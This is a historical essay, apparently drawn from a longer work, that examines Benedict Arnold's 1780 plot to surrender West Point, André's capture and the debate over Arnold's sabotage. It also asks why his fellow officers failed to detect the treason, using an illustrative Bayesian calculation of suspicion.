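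Sparks thinks Arnold's earlier letter about a John Anderson strengthened Tallmadge's suspicions, since the prisoner had given that name. Tallmadge first saw André after the guard brought him back. He watched André pace the room and turn on his heel, and concluded that he was a trained soldier. Tallmadge learned who he was the next afternoon, when André wrote to Washington and handed Tallmadge the letter to read.

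Tallmadge wrote his memoir for his children and was still working on it more than 44 years after the capture, since it mentions his brother's death in April 1825. He makes mistakes, such as putting the French army's arrival in 1779, and by then he knew that suspicion of Arnold would have been justified. His part in the recall is still credible, because Jameson's order to bring the prisoner back survives. But in that order Jameson gives the risk that a British party might rescue "Anderson" as his reason for the change, and expresses no distrust of Arnold.

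The evidence for the bolder proposal is Tallmadge's own account. He probably meant to ride to West Point and arrest Arnold. He writes that after reading André's letter he would have acted without hesitation if Jameson's note, which would reach Arnold before he could, had not already been sent. Tallmadge read the letter at about three in the afternoon on 24 September, and Arnold did not get the note until the next morning, so Tallmadge might have had time, though he could not have known it.

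The recall probably also delayed Jameson's note, because Lieutenant Allen, who was carrying it, brought the prisoner back to North Castle before setting out again.

### Arnold's escape

The messenger carrying the papers rode towards Hartford by the lower road, which Washington had taken on his way there. Washington came back by the upper road, so they missed each other. When the messenger learned this, he turned back. On his way through Lower Salem, where André was now under guard, he picked up André's letter to Washington.

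Washington meant to reach Arnold's headquarters on the evening of 24 September, but near Fishkill he met Luzerne, the French minister, who wanted to talk, and he stayed there overnight. The next morning he stopped to inspect redoubts on the east bank and sent two aides ahead to tell the Arnolds not to delay breakfast for him.

Allen delivered Jameson's note during Arnold's breakfast with the aides. Sparks says Arnold opened it at the table, while Elliot writes that he met the messenger after going out to give some orders. Washington later heard that a letter had left Arnold agitated, so somebody had seen his reaction. Arnold told the aides that he had to cross to West Point, spoke briefly to his wife upstairs, and rode to the river at about ten o'clock.

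Arnold ordered his barge crew to row for the *Vulture*, telling them he was going aboard under a flag of truce and had to hurry back to meet Washington. He promised them two gallons of rum. As they passed Verplanck's Point he held up a white handkerchief. Livingston, who had fired on the *Vulture* three days earlier, thought the barge was traveling under a flag of truce and let it through. Once aboard, Arnold told his crew they were prisoners. Clinton later released them.

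Washington wrote to Congress the next day, in the letter printed as *Washington's Reports*, that he had reached the house at about noon. He crossed to West Point to find Arnold, but Colonel Lamb had not seen him. When Washington returned that afternoon, Hamilton gave him Jameson's packet. Washington sent Hamilton and another aide galloping to King's Ferry, but Arnold had a head start of about six hours.

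Flexner, in *Benedict Arnold*, criticises Washington for then waiting until evening to alert West Point, although he could not know whether Arnold had accomplices there and the wind was right for British ships to come up the river. Flexner thinks the shock left him unable to think clearly. Washington had a reason for secrecy at first, since he hoped to catch Arnold before anyone could warn him. But Lamb was with him at the house and could have readied the garrison quietly. Hamilton, on his own initiative, wrote from King's Ferry to warn Greene, who was commanding the main army, to be ready to march.

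The delay did no harm. André's capture had left the British waiting for news, and Clinton probably heard nothing until the *Vulture* reached New York the next day. During the night, the wind also became unfavorable for an attack.

A board of fourteen generals examined André at Tappan on 29 September and found that he was a spy and ought to die. Washington discreetly offered to exchange him for Arnold, but Clinton would not give up a defector. André asked to be shot as a soldier rather than hanged. Washington refused, and the Americans hanged André on 2 October.

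### Patriots or plunderers?

Washington called André's captors "men of great virtue" before he knew their names. On 7 October, in a letter printed with *Washington's Order to Execute Arnold*, he named them and recommended "a handsome gratuity". Congress gave each man a silver medal and a pension of $200 a year.

In 1817 Paulding asked Congress for a larger pension. Tallmadge, by then a congressman, opposed the request and said André had told him that the men pulled off André's boots to look for plunder. The captors' supporters replied the same year with *Vindication of the captors of Major André*. In his letter to Washington, André had simply called them "some volunteers", but he was asking for decent treatment and had little reason to insult them.

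The captors' own evidence can support either view. Williams asked André for his horse, his watch and a hundred guineas, which sounds like a robber's demand but may have been a test. The men refused far more money than they could have earned honestly, but André did not have it with him, and they might have walked into a trap trying to collect it. They kept his horse and watch and shared the proceeds with the four men on the hill. Military custom allowed this, and state law let people keep cattle they stopped on the way to New York. Someone could therefore go out to serve the American side and also hope to profit from it.

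Historians still disagree about André's captors. *The Rise and Fall of John André's Captors in Popular Culture*, in Journal of the American Revolution, contrasts Alexander Rose, who describes them as Skinners who mugged André, with John Evangelist Walsh, who calls them patriotic militiamen. DiSanto (2022), in *Major André's Captors Revisited*, argues from their service records that writers have often misidentified them as Skinners. Those records are good evidence that the men had served, but cannot show their motives that morning. They probably acted out of both patriotism and a desire to rob him.

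If André's captors were there to stop traffic with the enemy, the Americans had an informal guard on a stretch of road beyond the army's regular patrols. If they were only looking for someone to rob, his capture was much closer to luck. Robbery would also help explain why they searched his boots, when Boyd had been satisfied with the pass. The case against André and Arnold does not depend on the captors' motives, because it rests on the papers and André's own admissions.

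### Luck, routine, initiative and mistakes

The table classifies the main steps and shows whom each one helped. "Routine" includes precautions and ordinary procedures, and "initiative" means a subordinate acted without orders.

| Step | Kind | Whom it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Livingston fires on the *Vulture* | Initiative | Americans, if it frightened Smith |
| Arnold leaves before anyone has arranged André's return | Conspirator's mistake | Americans |
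| André changes his coat and keeps the papers | Conspirator's mistake | Americans |
| Boyd reads the pass and advises waiting for daylight | Routine | Both: he let André go on, but delayed him |
| André meets the three men at Tarrytown | Luck, or initiative if they were on watch | Americans |
| André calls himself a British officer | Conspirator's mistake | Americans |
| Jameson sends the papers to Washington | Initiative | Americans |
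| Jameson notifies Arnold | Routine | Arnold |
| Tallmadge has André brought back | Initiative | Americans |
| The messenger misses Washington | Luck | Arnold |
| Luzerne delays Washington | Luck | Probably Arnold |
| Livingston lets the barge pass under a white handkerchief | Routine | Arnold |
| Hamilton warns Greene | Initiative | Americans |

Some of these labels are debatable. Changing coats was reasonable for a man travelling by land, since a British uniform might have got André arrested sooner, but the change also exposed him to hanging as a spy. Keeping the papers is harder to excuse, because without them his captors would have had only a suspicious stranger with a genuine pass. Even with the papers in his stockings, André would probably have reached New York if he had shown Paulding the pass before saying who he was.

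## How much of the weakness was Arnold's doing

André's papers described a fortress with about half the men it needed, walls that would burn, and batteries that might have no crew when an attack began. Arnold certainly gave that description to the enemy, but how far he caused the weaknesses is less clear, because West Point was already in poor condition when he took command.

### Sabotage or neglect

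Sparks argued in 1835 that Arnold had weakened West Point methodically, writing that Arnold's earlier troop movements had "prepared the way" for scattering and surrendering the garrison. On this reading, the woodcutters, the alarm orders and the sinking chain were all part of one plan, and Arnold found a separate pretext for each.

The secret letters that Van Doren printed strengthen the case against Arnold. Hollon recounts that Arnold, before he had the command, assured André that the British could take the post "without loss". He could hardly have kept that promise with a full garrison in the redoubts, and by 13 September almost half his militia were elsewhere.

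Some Americans assumed at once that Arnold had arranged everything. According to an early report in Documenting the American South, he had told André in writing how he would conduct the defence "so as to render the Reduction certain and easy". But the writer was piecing together hearsay, and wrongly thought that forty militiamen had captured André.

The case for blaming neglect begins with events before Arnold came. Snow and fire had damaged the works, Howe had been slow to repair them, and Washington had taken away the Continentals. He was short of men everywhere. According to the Library of Congress, he put his whole army at 10,000 in April, including 2,800 men who had already completed their service, and he was about to send regiments south. Hollon blames Washington's "nearly obsessive desire to retake New York City" for the neglect of West Point in the autumn of 1779.

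When Arnold hinted in June that command of West Point would suit him, Washington replied, by Sparks's account, that the main army would cover the post and it would need only a small garrison. Arnold therefore had little need to dismantle the defences. He could use the militia as labourers, complain truthfully about shortages and let the works go on decaying. For his first few weeks in command, he did not know whether the British would pay for the post.

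Hollon accepts much of both arguments, writing that West Point became more vulnerable "through happenstance and design". Hollon draws on Palmer's *The River and the Rock* (1969) for the winter damage, and on Arnold's orders and letters and the biographies by Randall (1990) and Brumwell (2018) for Arnold's own measures. Hollon argues that the weather, the missing men and the poor supplies let Arnold "critically weaken West Point without raising suspicions". Nathaniel Philbrick, in American Heritage's *George Washington, Benedict Arnold, and the Fate of the American Revolution* (2026), concentrates on motive more than the forts. He describes a "gradual creep toward treason" in a country at its lowest point.

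The surviving numbers allow a rough estimate of Arnold's share of the shortage of men. The post was between 1,157 and 1,407 men short of the 2,400 on Villefranche's list. The only large party he certainly sent away was the 200 woodcutters, who made up 14 to 17 per cent of the shortage. If he also sent away every other detached militiaman except the 200 guards Lamb had supplied, his share rises to 652 men, or 46 to 56 per cent.

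Arnold was probably less responsible for the unfinished repairs, since an honest commander with the same workers would have left nearly three quarters of Kościuszko's list undone.

### Washington's emergency orders

On 25 September Washington crossed to West Point before he knew of the treason, and the condition of the defences disgusted him, according to Emerging Revolutionary War. He did not connect it with any plot. A few hours later he had to prepare the post for an attack that might come that night. Hollon thinks Arnold and André had chosen that night for it.

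The orders Washington gave over the next two days are useful evidence because he only had time to address what he thought most dangerous. Hollon summarises the first batch. The later instructions are in the *Letter from George Washington to Commanding Officer at West Point*, dated 27 September.

| Order | Whose arrangement it changed |
|---|---|
| Call in the militia cutting firewood | Arnold's |
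| Put more men in the redoubts | Partly Arnold's, partly Washington's own |
| Send in Brigadier General Anthony Wayne's brigade | Washington's own, from July |
| Distribute the troops to their posts, with ten days' provisions | Possibly Arnold's |
| Keep Gouvion at West Point to help | Nobody's |
| Summon Colonel Livingston from Verplanck's Point | Nobody's, but Washington did not yet know whom he could trust |

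Washington's recall of the woodcutters is the clearest reversal of a decision Arnold had made. Lamb had objected in August to sending them out. But a loyal commander would also have recalled them if he expected an attack that night, so the recall shows that their absence was dangerous by late September, not whether Arnold was wrong to send them in August.

Washington's decision to leave West Point mostly to militia had deprived it of far more trained men than anything Arnold did. With so few regulars, the fortress was safe only while its commander was loyal and the main army stood between it and the British. Washington reversed that decision when he brought in Wayne's Pennsylvania Continentals.

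On 3 August Washington had told Arnold to keep food inside each separate work. Washington's later order for the troops to carry ten days' supply with them may mean that Arnold had not done so, or Washington may have been adding to what was there.

Some of Washington's orders addressed risks other than weak defences. American Heritage's *1780 225 Years Ago* explains that he changed commanders along the Hudson in case Arnold had put collaborators in charge. He also warned on 27 September that the enemy would have learned about the defences from Arnold, a danger that reinforcements could not remove.

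Hollon's summary does not mention the chain, the repairs or the guards at Fishkill. Washington may have thought the guards should stay where they were. Nobody could have mended the chain or the walls overnight, so their omission does not show that he thought them sound.

### What Greene found

Greene took command on 9 October. He brought four brigades to relieve the Pennsylvanians, whom Washington, in his words to Congress, had "thrown in" when Arnold fled. Greene therefore had a stronger force than Arnold's militia, and nobody doubted his loyalty.

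Greene was dismayed all the same. On 11 October, in *Nathanael Greene to Timothy Pickering about the garrison at West Point*, he complained of "so much to do, so little time to do it in". He needed more artificers, many of the boats needed repair, and he had winter barracks to build. He had even stopped an artillery company from leaving until more men arrived. Two days later he told Washington that the works were "very incomplete" and that "very little has been done to them this campaign". He still had too few men to both stand guard and rebuild.

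Greene's words "this campaign" covered more than Arnold's time. Greene reported 104 days after the engineers' estimates of 1 July. Howe had charge of the repairs for the first 35 of those days, Arnold for the next 51, and loyal officers for the last 18. Arnold was in charge the longest and deserves a large share of the blame for how little got done. But Howe had made slow progress too, even though he had a bigger garrison for most of July and Kościuszko to direct the work. Hollon thinks Greene's findings confirmed Bauman's complaint in August that the army changed commanders too often for anyone to organise the repairs.

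The food shortage also outlasted Arnold. McDougall, who briefly succeeded him, found little flour on 2 October. Greene had none on the 13th, and Heath, who followed Greene, reported the same problem two weeks later. About two months after that, beef and rum ran out as well. Arnold's suspected profiteering might have worsened the first of these shortages, but it cannot explain the winter ones.

Greene's report is weaker evidence against sabotage than it first appears. A garrison can recover quickly when its men return, but neglected works stay in disrepair until someone repairs them, so their poor condition in October does not show who neglected them. It matters more that Greene called the works incomplete and did not describe deliberate damage, though he had every reason to blame Arnold if he could. In *Nathanael Greene to George Clinton*, he blamed Arnold for the enemy's knowledge of the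 works but mentioned their condition without saying who was responsible.

### Why weaken a post he could surrender?

If Arnold meant to hand over West Point, he could not rely on leaving it alone and simply ordering the garrison to surrender, because other people would have had to obey him. Lamb commanded on the west bank, and Arnold had told him nothing of the plan. Livingston fired on the *Vulture* without waiting for orders.

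Americans in the Highlands had already refused an invitation to surrender. In October 1777 the British approached Fort Constitution, across the river from West Point, under a white flag, and the garrison fired on them. When the British came back in force, the Americans had gone. Soldiers at West Point had also defied their own officers twice in 1780. About a hundred Massachusetts men marched out on New Year's Day because they thought their enlistments had expired. In May nearly 400 Connecticut men announced that they were leaving, and one of them nicked a colonel with a bayonet when he pleaded with them to stay.

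Arnold could not be sure that such men would lay down their arms on his order. If they refused, a full garrison might have held out until help came, whereas small parties scattered through the hills would have had little choice but to surrender. Weakening the post was therefore a sensible precaution in case they disobeyed.

The weakness would also have helped the surrender look like a defeat, though probably not for long. Arnold had asked the British to compensate him for the property and army pay he would lose by changing sides, so he expected the Americans to find out what he had done. He needed his officers to believe in the defence only until it was over. In one version of the plan that Hollon describes, he would also have needed to convince Washington. Arnold was to ask him for help when the attack began and then give up the fortress, so that the British could destroy the relief force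 as it hurried north. With half the men he needed, Arnold could have made that request very convincingly.

Clinton had his own reason to prefer a weak garrison. He feared that Arnold's offer was a trap, and a few hundred badly supplied militia would have been much less dangerous to troops landing below the forts than several thousand Continentals. By sending him figures on how many men were away, Arnold also offered him reassurance.

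Arnold had good reasons to weaken West Point, but the post was already so short of men that he did not have to weaken it much.

### Could the British have taken it without him?

In general orders printed in HistoryCentral's *To the President of Congress*, Washington told the army on 26 September that the British had turned to treachery after "despairing of carrying their point by force". He was trying to steady his soldiers after the previous day's shock, and he had just spent a night preparing for the kind of attack he said the British had given up on.

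Clinton had reason to be confident. His troops had overrun two Highland forts in an afternoon in 1777, and he wrote that he knew the ground at West Point "tolerably well" from that campaign. But Kościuszko's forts and redoubts had not yet been built. Some of the other British informants thought an assault could take the stronghold, and the British wanted Arnold to confirm it.

The British had a different opportunity the previous winter, when the Hudson froze. Their troops could have crossed the ice instead of landing from ships under fire, and the snow would have kept Washington from sending reinforcements. Washington worried about such an attack, but none came. Clinton had taken a large part of his army south to besiege Charleston, so his failure to attack then is little evidence of what he might have done in September.

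By September the main army was close enough to reinforce West Point. Greene's four brigades left Orangetown on the morning of 7 October, and he took command at West Point on the 9th. Help was therefore about two days away at an ordinary pace, and less by forced march. An honest commander only had to hold the principal forts for a day or two until it arrived. That was possible with 1,000 men if the attackers were slow, and much more likely with the 2,000 or so he could have had by calling in his detachments.

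Clinton told the British government that he had been determined "not to make the attempt but under such particular security" as a settled plan with Arnold would give him. He wrote this after André's execution, when he had to justify sending André, so he had reason to make the meeting sound essential. But his actions are consistent with the claim. After 25 September he had troops already embarked and could question Arnold about West Point in person, yet he did not attack. By the time he heard that the plot had failed, Washington was already manning the redoubts, so Clinton had lost the chance of surprise and Arnold's help from inside.

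A sudden assault in mid-September would probably have succeeded even against a loyal commander as short of men as Arnold was. The British would have suffered many more casualties than if Arnold had surrendered the fortress, and they would have had to attack without his figures. Clinton would probably not have taken the risk. He still wanted the fortress the following spring, but he never attacked it.

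### Which decisions were sabotage

A decision counts as sabotage only if it left West Point weaker than an honest commander would have left it, and Arnold made it for that purpose. His secret letters prove that he meant to betray the post, but not that he gave every order with that aim.

| Decision | Judgment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving André the papers | Sabotage | No honest purpose is possible |
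| Keeping the woodcutters away in September | Sabotage, very probably | Arnold knew an attack was coming because he was arranging it |
| Sending the woodcutters out in August | Undecided | The post needed fuel |
| Sending other militia on unnamed errands | Undecided | Arnold left no breakdown |
| The alarm orders | Undecided | They also saved gunners |
| Not trying a temporary repair of the chain | Undecided, leaning towards sabotage | He had the time, but perhaps not the craftsmen or materials |
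| Leaving the abatis weak | Undecided, leaning towards sabotage | The work needed only axes and labour |
| Leaving most of the building work unfinished | Not sabotage on the evidence | No commander could have finished it |
| Keeping guards at Fishkill, crews at King's Ferry and troops on the lines | Not sabotage on the evidence | An honest commander would have kept most of them |
| Sending the Continentals away in July | Not Arnold's decision | Washington ordered it |

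The woodcutters appear twice because Arnold knew more in September than he had in August. In August he had to prepare for winter and had no firm agreement with the British. By 11 September he was trying to meet André, and for the next two weeks he left 200 men cutting wood when he could have moved them into the redoubts.

The alarm orders are the hardest to judge. They gave some of the works very few gunners. In the text printed by croton.news, the captain at Fort Putnam was to send an officer and twelve men to Wyllys' Redoubt, but only a non-commissioned officer and three men to Webb's. The order sending the artificers to Fort Arnold, however, was "agreeable to former Orders", so that part was not new on 5 September, though the former orders may also have been Arnold's. A copy of the alarm orders from Howe's time would show which batteries lost their gunners after Arnold arrived.

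## Why the officers around Arnold did not see the pattern

The officers around Arnold had not seen his letters to André, which historians can now compare with his orders. Several still noticed that something was wrong. Lamb objected to losing his men, Sheldon received a letter he could not make sense of, and Arnold's aides thought he was dishonest about money. But there is no good evidence that any of them suspected treason before André's capture on 23 September.

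### Who knew what before 23 September

| Officer | What he knew | What he seems to have made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Arnold had turned down a field command; militia held West Point and the works needed repair; Arnold had gone to Dobbs Ferry; Robinson wanted an interview | A lame general was doing his job, and a Loyalist wanted his property back |
| Lamb | Hay had 400 of his men; the works were in poor condition; Robinson had written to Arnold | Arnold was managing the garrison badly, and Robinson's property was no business of the army |
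| Livingston | Smith had leave to pass the guard boats at night; letters from the *Vulture* came through his post | Arnold was gathering intelligence |
| Parsons | "Gustavus" had written to "John Anderson" about profits | Two merchants were doing business |
| Sheldon | Arnold expected a visitor from New York, signed himself "Gustavus" and had an odd letter from "Anderson" | Arnold was protecting an agent |
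| Tallmadge | He was to send a John Anderson to headquarters if one appeared | Nothing unusual, until the capture |
| Varick and Franks, Arnold's aides | Arnold's handling of the stores and his friendship with Smith | Arnold was greedy and kept bad company |

Lamb came closest to seeing the detachments, the repairs and the contacts with the enemy together. He commanded the garrison, so he knew how many men were missing and could look at the chain and the walls himself. He also heard about Robinson's letter, but that was the one contact Arnold was willing to talk about. The letters about John Anderson had gone to officers on the other side of the river.

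Varick was Arnold's secretary and probably saw more of the official paperwork than anyone else. On 17 September he, Franks, Lamb and Smith all dined at Arnold's table. Between them, Lamb and the aides knew that the garrison was shrinking and that a letter had come from a Loyalist aboard a British warship, and they suspected Arnold of profiteering. They did not pool this information, and could hardly have done so in front of him.

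The officers sometimes dealt with one another directly. Livingston apparently got the ammunition he fired at the *Vulture* from Lamb, who grumbled in a letter quoted in *The Crisis of the Revolution* that shooting at a ship with a four-pounder was "a waste of powder". But their business was supplies, and neither had any reason to describe Arnold's behaviour to the other.

André was the first officer apart from Arnold to have the garrison's numbers, the weaknesses of the fortifications and proof of a secret contact all at once, in the papers he carried in his stockings. Jameson was the first other American officer to have them, after André's capture. He recognised Arnold's handwriting but still would not act against him. Sparks found no proof that Jameson ever lost confidence in Arnold, even after he agreed with Tallmadge that the prisoner was a soldier. The scattering of the evidence therefore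 explains much of the officers' failure to see the pattern, but not all of it.

### Complaints that went to Arnold

An officer who saw something wrong would normally report it to his commander, who in this case was Arnold. According to Mark, Lamb warned Arnold that the garrison was weak and lacked security. This gave Arnold a chance to find out how much his officers had noticed. Sheldon sent Arnold the puzzling letter from "Anderson", and Arnold explained it to him. When the boatman Samuel Colquhoun questioned the need to row in the dark, Arnold eventually threatened to arrest him.

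Robinson's letter was the clearest case of news about Arnold's contacts reaching Washington by another route. As a result, Arnold could not hold the open meeting that Robinson had proposed and had to take the greater risk of bringing André ashore at night.

### The aides' quarrel over Smith

Richard Varick and David Franks did not want to think badly of Arnold. Varick had known him for years. Journal of the American Revolution's *The 3rd New Jersey Regiment’s Ticonderoga Vendetta* (2017) describes an earlier dispute in which an officer named White attacked Varick. Varick wrote that he was carrying a pair of pistols and that Gates and Arnold had both advised him to go armed.

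By September 1780 both aides disliked Joshua Hett Smith. Mark says they thought he was a bad influence who fed Arnold's greed. Their dislike led to an open quarrel at dinner on 23 September, a few hours after Smith had escorted André, the adjutant general of the British army, through the American posts and left him near the Croton River. Witnesses later described the quarrel to a court of inquiry. When the butter ran out, oil was served instead, and Arnold remarked that it had cost eighty dollars. Smith said that this meant eighty pence, mocking Congress's paper money, which had lost nearly all its value. The aides took offence, and Arnold afterwards reproached them for being rude to his guest.

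Arnold's escape put the aides under suspicion too. He wrote to Washington from the *Vulture* that they knew nothing, but his word could not help them much. JTA's *Benedict Arnold's Aide* records that Franks was arrested and acquitted, but was not satisfied and asked for a court of inquiry, which exonerated him completely. Varick also pressed Washington for an inquiry. Knowlton's *Properly Arranged and So Correctly Recorded* quotes his plea that a young man's happiness depended on "a fair & unblemished reputation". Varick wanted the court to examine his whole military career, which Washington thought improper.

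The court cleared Varick. Its members could look at evidence that nobody had put together in September. Parsons had read the "Gustavus" letter that month, and Princeton University has a copy that was made for the inquiry and certified by Washington's secretary, Robert H. Harrison. Albert Bushnell Hart later edited the court's record as *The Varick court of inquiry* (1907).

The aides had a reason to tell the court that they had suspected only greed and bad company. If they had admitted suspecting treason, they would have had to explain why they kept quiet. But their testimony is not the only evidence that they disliked Smith, because they had quarrelled with him in front of others at dinner two days before anyone at headquarters heard of the plot. A quarrel at dinner would have been an unlikely response if they had thought that he and Arnold were selling the fortress.

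### How greed hid treason

Once the aides believed that Arnold was making money on the side, they could explain most of what he did. A general with illegal business would be secretive about his letters and short-tempered when questioned. He would cultivate a well-connected lawyer near the enemy's lines. He might even write to New York under a false name about risks, profits and ready money. A traitor would do all of this too, so the aides could not tell from it whether Arnold was a profiteer or a traitor.

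Arnold's reputation made greed an easier explanation than treason. Everyone knew about his court-martial, so an officer who learned that he was trading secretly from West Point would have assumed he was again using his command to make money. He was also known for his temper, which seemed enough to explain why he would overrule a colonel.

Earlier accusations against Arnold had also failed. Lieutenant Colonel John Brown brought charges against him after the Canadian campaign, and Congress dismissed them. Isaac N. Arnold, a very distant relation, writes in his sympathetic biography *The Life of Benedict Arnold* (1879) that Congress found them "cruel and groundless". Pennsylvania then accused him, and the National Archives note that the court-martial dismissed the most serious charges. A junior officer thinking of accusing him again would have known how those attempts ended.

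The aides seem to have treated greed as a complete explanation for Arnold's behavior, but a man who would cheat his own army for money might also take money from the enemy. Greed was part of why Arnold was selling West Point.

### His record, his rank and the state of the post

Arnold's war record gave officers good reason to trust him. He had lost money and the full use of a leg in the American service, and few people would expect a man who had lost so much for a cause to betray it. Some of the officers best placed to judge him had also served in his campaigns. Lamb had been with him at Quebec and was badly wounded there. Isaac Arnold adds that Benedict advanced £1,000 in 1777 to help Lamb raise his regiment. Livingston had also been at Quebec, under General Richard Montgomery. They knew that Arnold was brave and could be generous, but they could not have known that he had changed sides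 in 1779.

Arnold's rank explains why people obeyed him more than why they trusted him. Major Kierse, the quartermaster at Stony Point, had orders to supply Smith with a boat whenever he wanted one. Livingston told the guard boats to let Smith through. Neither man had to believe anything in particular about Smith's errand, because a major general had ordered it and would answer for it.

General shortages of men and supplies made the weakness of the post look ordinary. On 10 September a militia officer at West Point wrote home that the junior officers due to join his regiment had not come, and that duty had been so hard on the others that he had appointed two ensigns himself. The New-York Historical Society's *Sebastian Bauman correspondence*, mostly from 1779 to 1781, includes letters about the serious situation at West Point and the lack of clothing and supplies. Bauman, who commanded the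 artillery, had reason to complain under any commander.

Hollon's account supports his complaint to Alexander Hamilton on 13 August about the constant changes of commander. The commander changed three times in eight months. Heath replaced McDougall on 5 December 1779, Howe replaced Heath in February, and Arnold replaced Howe in August.

The commander at West Point had changed so often that nobody could say how one normally behaved. When Arnold moved men and changed the alarm orders, he looked like another new general rearranging the post to suit himself. Bauman was one of the few people who could have compared Arnold with the earlier commanders, because he had stayed through all the changes. He was still commanding the artillery in August 1781, when he wrote the letter catalogued as *Sebastian Bauman to Henry Knox on Bauman's transfer and military supplies*.

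Bauman's complaint also reached Washington's headquarters without going through Arnold. But he wrote it only ten days after Arnold took command, before most of the decisions that now look suspicious. The pattern he had found was real, but it came from how the army ran the post. Anyone at headquarters who remembered his letter in September would have had another innocent explanation for the slow repairs.

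Arnold's record was probably the most important of these explanations, and the best evidence is Jameson's behaviour. A stranger had Arnold's notes on the forts in his stockings. A shortage of men or a change of commander could not explain that, and profiteering could not easily explain it, but Jameson still thought it might be a British trick.

### Suspicions remembered afterwards

The best-known later story suggesting that people saw through Arnold is his sharp reaction to Lafayette's joke on the barge, but the officers seem to have made little of it until later. Sparks writes that they recalled his unease "afterwards", and *The Crisis of the Revolution* says the incident went "almost unnoticed at the time". Arnold may well have flinched, but a man with his temper might have snapped at that joke even if he were innocent, and the officers had no reason to remember it until they learned of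 his guilt.

The officers' next actions are better evidence of what they suspected than their later memories. Washington rode to Hartford the next morning, leaving Arnold in command of the fortress, and planned to stay at Arnold's house on the way back.

Even on 25 September, Washington found innocent explanations. In Sparks's account, as he crossed to West Point he said he was glad Arnold had gone ahead, because the garrison would now fire a salute. There was no salute, and the officer who met him had not seen Arnold for two days. Washington called this "extraordinary" and then spent an hour or two inspecting the fortifications. This story also depends on memory, but people trying to make themselves look perceptive are unlikely to have invented it.

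Mark writes that some people questioned Arnold's patriotism as soon as he arrived at West Point. He names none of them, and he cites a biography of Lamb published about seventy years later for that part of his account. James Thacher, an army surgeon, wrote in his published journal that Smith "had long been suspected of a predilection for the British interest". Lamb distrusted Smith, but Howe had employed him and recommended him to Arnold, so the suspicion cannot have been as widespread as Thacher implies.

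The treason changed how people told the story of Arnold's whole life. Sparks's biography begins with a boy who maimed young birds and scattered broken glass where other children walked. Isaac Arnold complained that the clouds the treason left over Benedict's name had "thrown their dark shadows backward as well as forward", and set out to describe his early career as people would have told it if he had died at Saratoga. He was pleading for his subject, but his approach helps clarify what Lamb and Washington knew. In August 1780 they still knew Arnold as the hero of Saratoga, with some discreditable business in Philadelphia.

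Hindsight also made innocent officers look guilty. André had addressed a letter to Sheldon as though he knew all about the meeting. When Washington sent Congress the record of André's examination, he pointed out a note in it meant to protect Sheldon from suspicion, and asked that the note be printed if Congress published the case. Livingston had let Smith through the guard boats and commanded the post nearest the *Vulture*. He expected Washington to question him severely, but Washington said he was glad to have had such an officer there. If people had judged Livingston as they later judged Arnold's unease on the barge, they could have made a fair case against him.

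### How suspicious should they have been?

A simple calculation shows why a series of slightly suspicious decisions should not have persuaded anyone that Arnold was a traitor. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 generals in his position would betray his post. This is the base rate, or the chance of treason before considering any evidence about Arnold himself. All the figures here are illustrative, since nobody can measure them.

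It also needs a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which is the probability of that evidence if the general is a traitor divided by its probability if he is loyal. Suppose 60 per cent of traitors and 50 per cent of loyal commanders would send men out to cut firewood. The ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. By Bayes' rule, the odds of treason after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

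The starting odds of treason are 1 to 999. Five routine decisions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, raise them to about 2.5 to 999, a probability of roughly 0.25 per cent. That is more than double the starting probability, but the general is still almost certainly loyal.

Now suppose someone discovers that the general has a private contact in New York and is hiding it from his own staff. If 40 per cent of traitors would do this and only 2 per cent of loyal commanders, the ratio is 20, and the odds of treason rise to about 50 to 999, a probability of 4.7 per cent. This one contact raises the odds far more than the five routine decisions did. The general is still probably loyal, and Washington could not have arrested him on that probability, but he could reasonably have asked who John Anderson was.

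| Assumptions (all illustrative) | Probability of treason |
|---|---|
| Base rate of 1 in 1,000, no other evidence | 0.1% |
| After five routine decisions, ratio 1.2 each | 0.25% |
| After the private contact as well, ratio 20 | 4.7% |
| The same, but with a ratio of 4 for the contact | 1.0% |
| The same as the 4.7% case, but with a base rate of 1 in 100 | 33% |

A general's reputation for greed can make a hidden contact in New York weaker evidence of treason. A greedy general is more likely to hide such a contact even if he is loyal, because he might be trading illegally. If that chance is 10 per cent instead of 2, the ratio falls from 20 to 4, and the probability of treason falls to about 1 per cent. Greed should also raise the starting odds, since it gives him a motive to sell out, but it would have to raise them fivefold to cancel this effect.

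The last row shows how much the result depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thought that 1 general in 100 might sell his post would reach a probability of one in three on the same evidence. Arnold's record led his colleagues to start from a very low figure instead. Jameson and Tallmadge may have disagreed about the same papers partly because their starting estimates differed.

Even the rise to 0.25 per cent is probably too large. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the decisions are independent, both among loyal commanders and among traitors. At West Point, many of them had a common cause. A post without enough men or supplies has to send soldiers out for wood, which leaves fewer to mend the walls and man the guns, and its commander writes letters complaining about all of it. Someone who knows about the shortage learns very little from the second, third or fourth of these.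 If the five decisions together deserve no more weight than one, they raise the probability only to 0.12 per cent, and the private contact then brings it to 2.3 per cent instead of 4.7.

Evidence that the shortage could not explain deserved more weight. For example, Arnold did not recall the woodcutters even after he warned Ebenezer Foote, who was supplying the cattle, of a possible attack. To notice this, someone had to know about both the warning and the missing men, but it was Foote who had received the warning and Lamb who knew about the men.

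## What discovery by accident implies for catching a subverted plan

Nobody at West Point put the evidence against Arnold together, and the Americans learned of his treason because three men happened to stop André on a road. A subverted plan is one that appears to serve its stated purpose but that someone has shaped to serve another. One might infer from the accidental discovery of Arnold's that most such plans succeed.

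Americans at the time also credited the discovery to Providence. Greene, who was commanding the main army in Washington's absence, credited a "providential train of circumstances" in the general orders of 26 September, printed by HistoryCentral. An aide to General James Clinton copied the same orders into an orderly book now held by the American Revolution Institute. Pendleton, in *Benedict Arnold's Treason*, wrote that Providence had exposed the plot "just as it was on the point of completion". They took comfort from this, but it might as easily have worried them, because if the army needed Providence to catch a traitorous general, it had no dependable way of doing so.

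### What the accident decided

If André had reached New York, the Americans would still have found Arnold out, at the latest when he put on a British uniform. The accident saved West Point by exposing him sooner.

Arnold's sixteen months of secret dealings, from May 1779 to September 1780, are a better measure of how long an insider could go undetected. In that time he was court-martialed, dined with Washington and took command of a fortress, and no American in authority discovered what he was doing.

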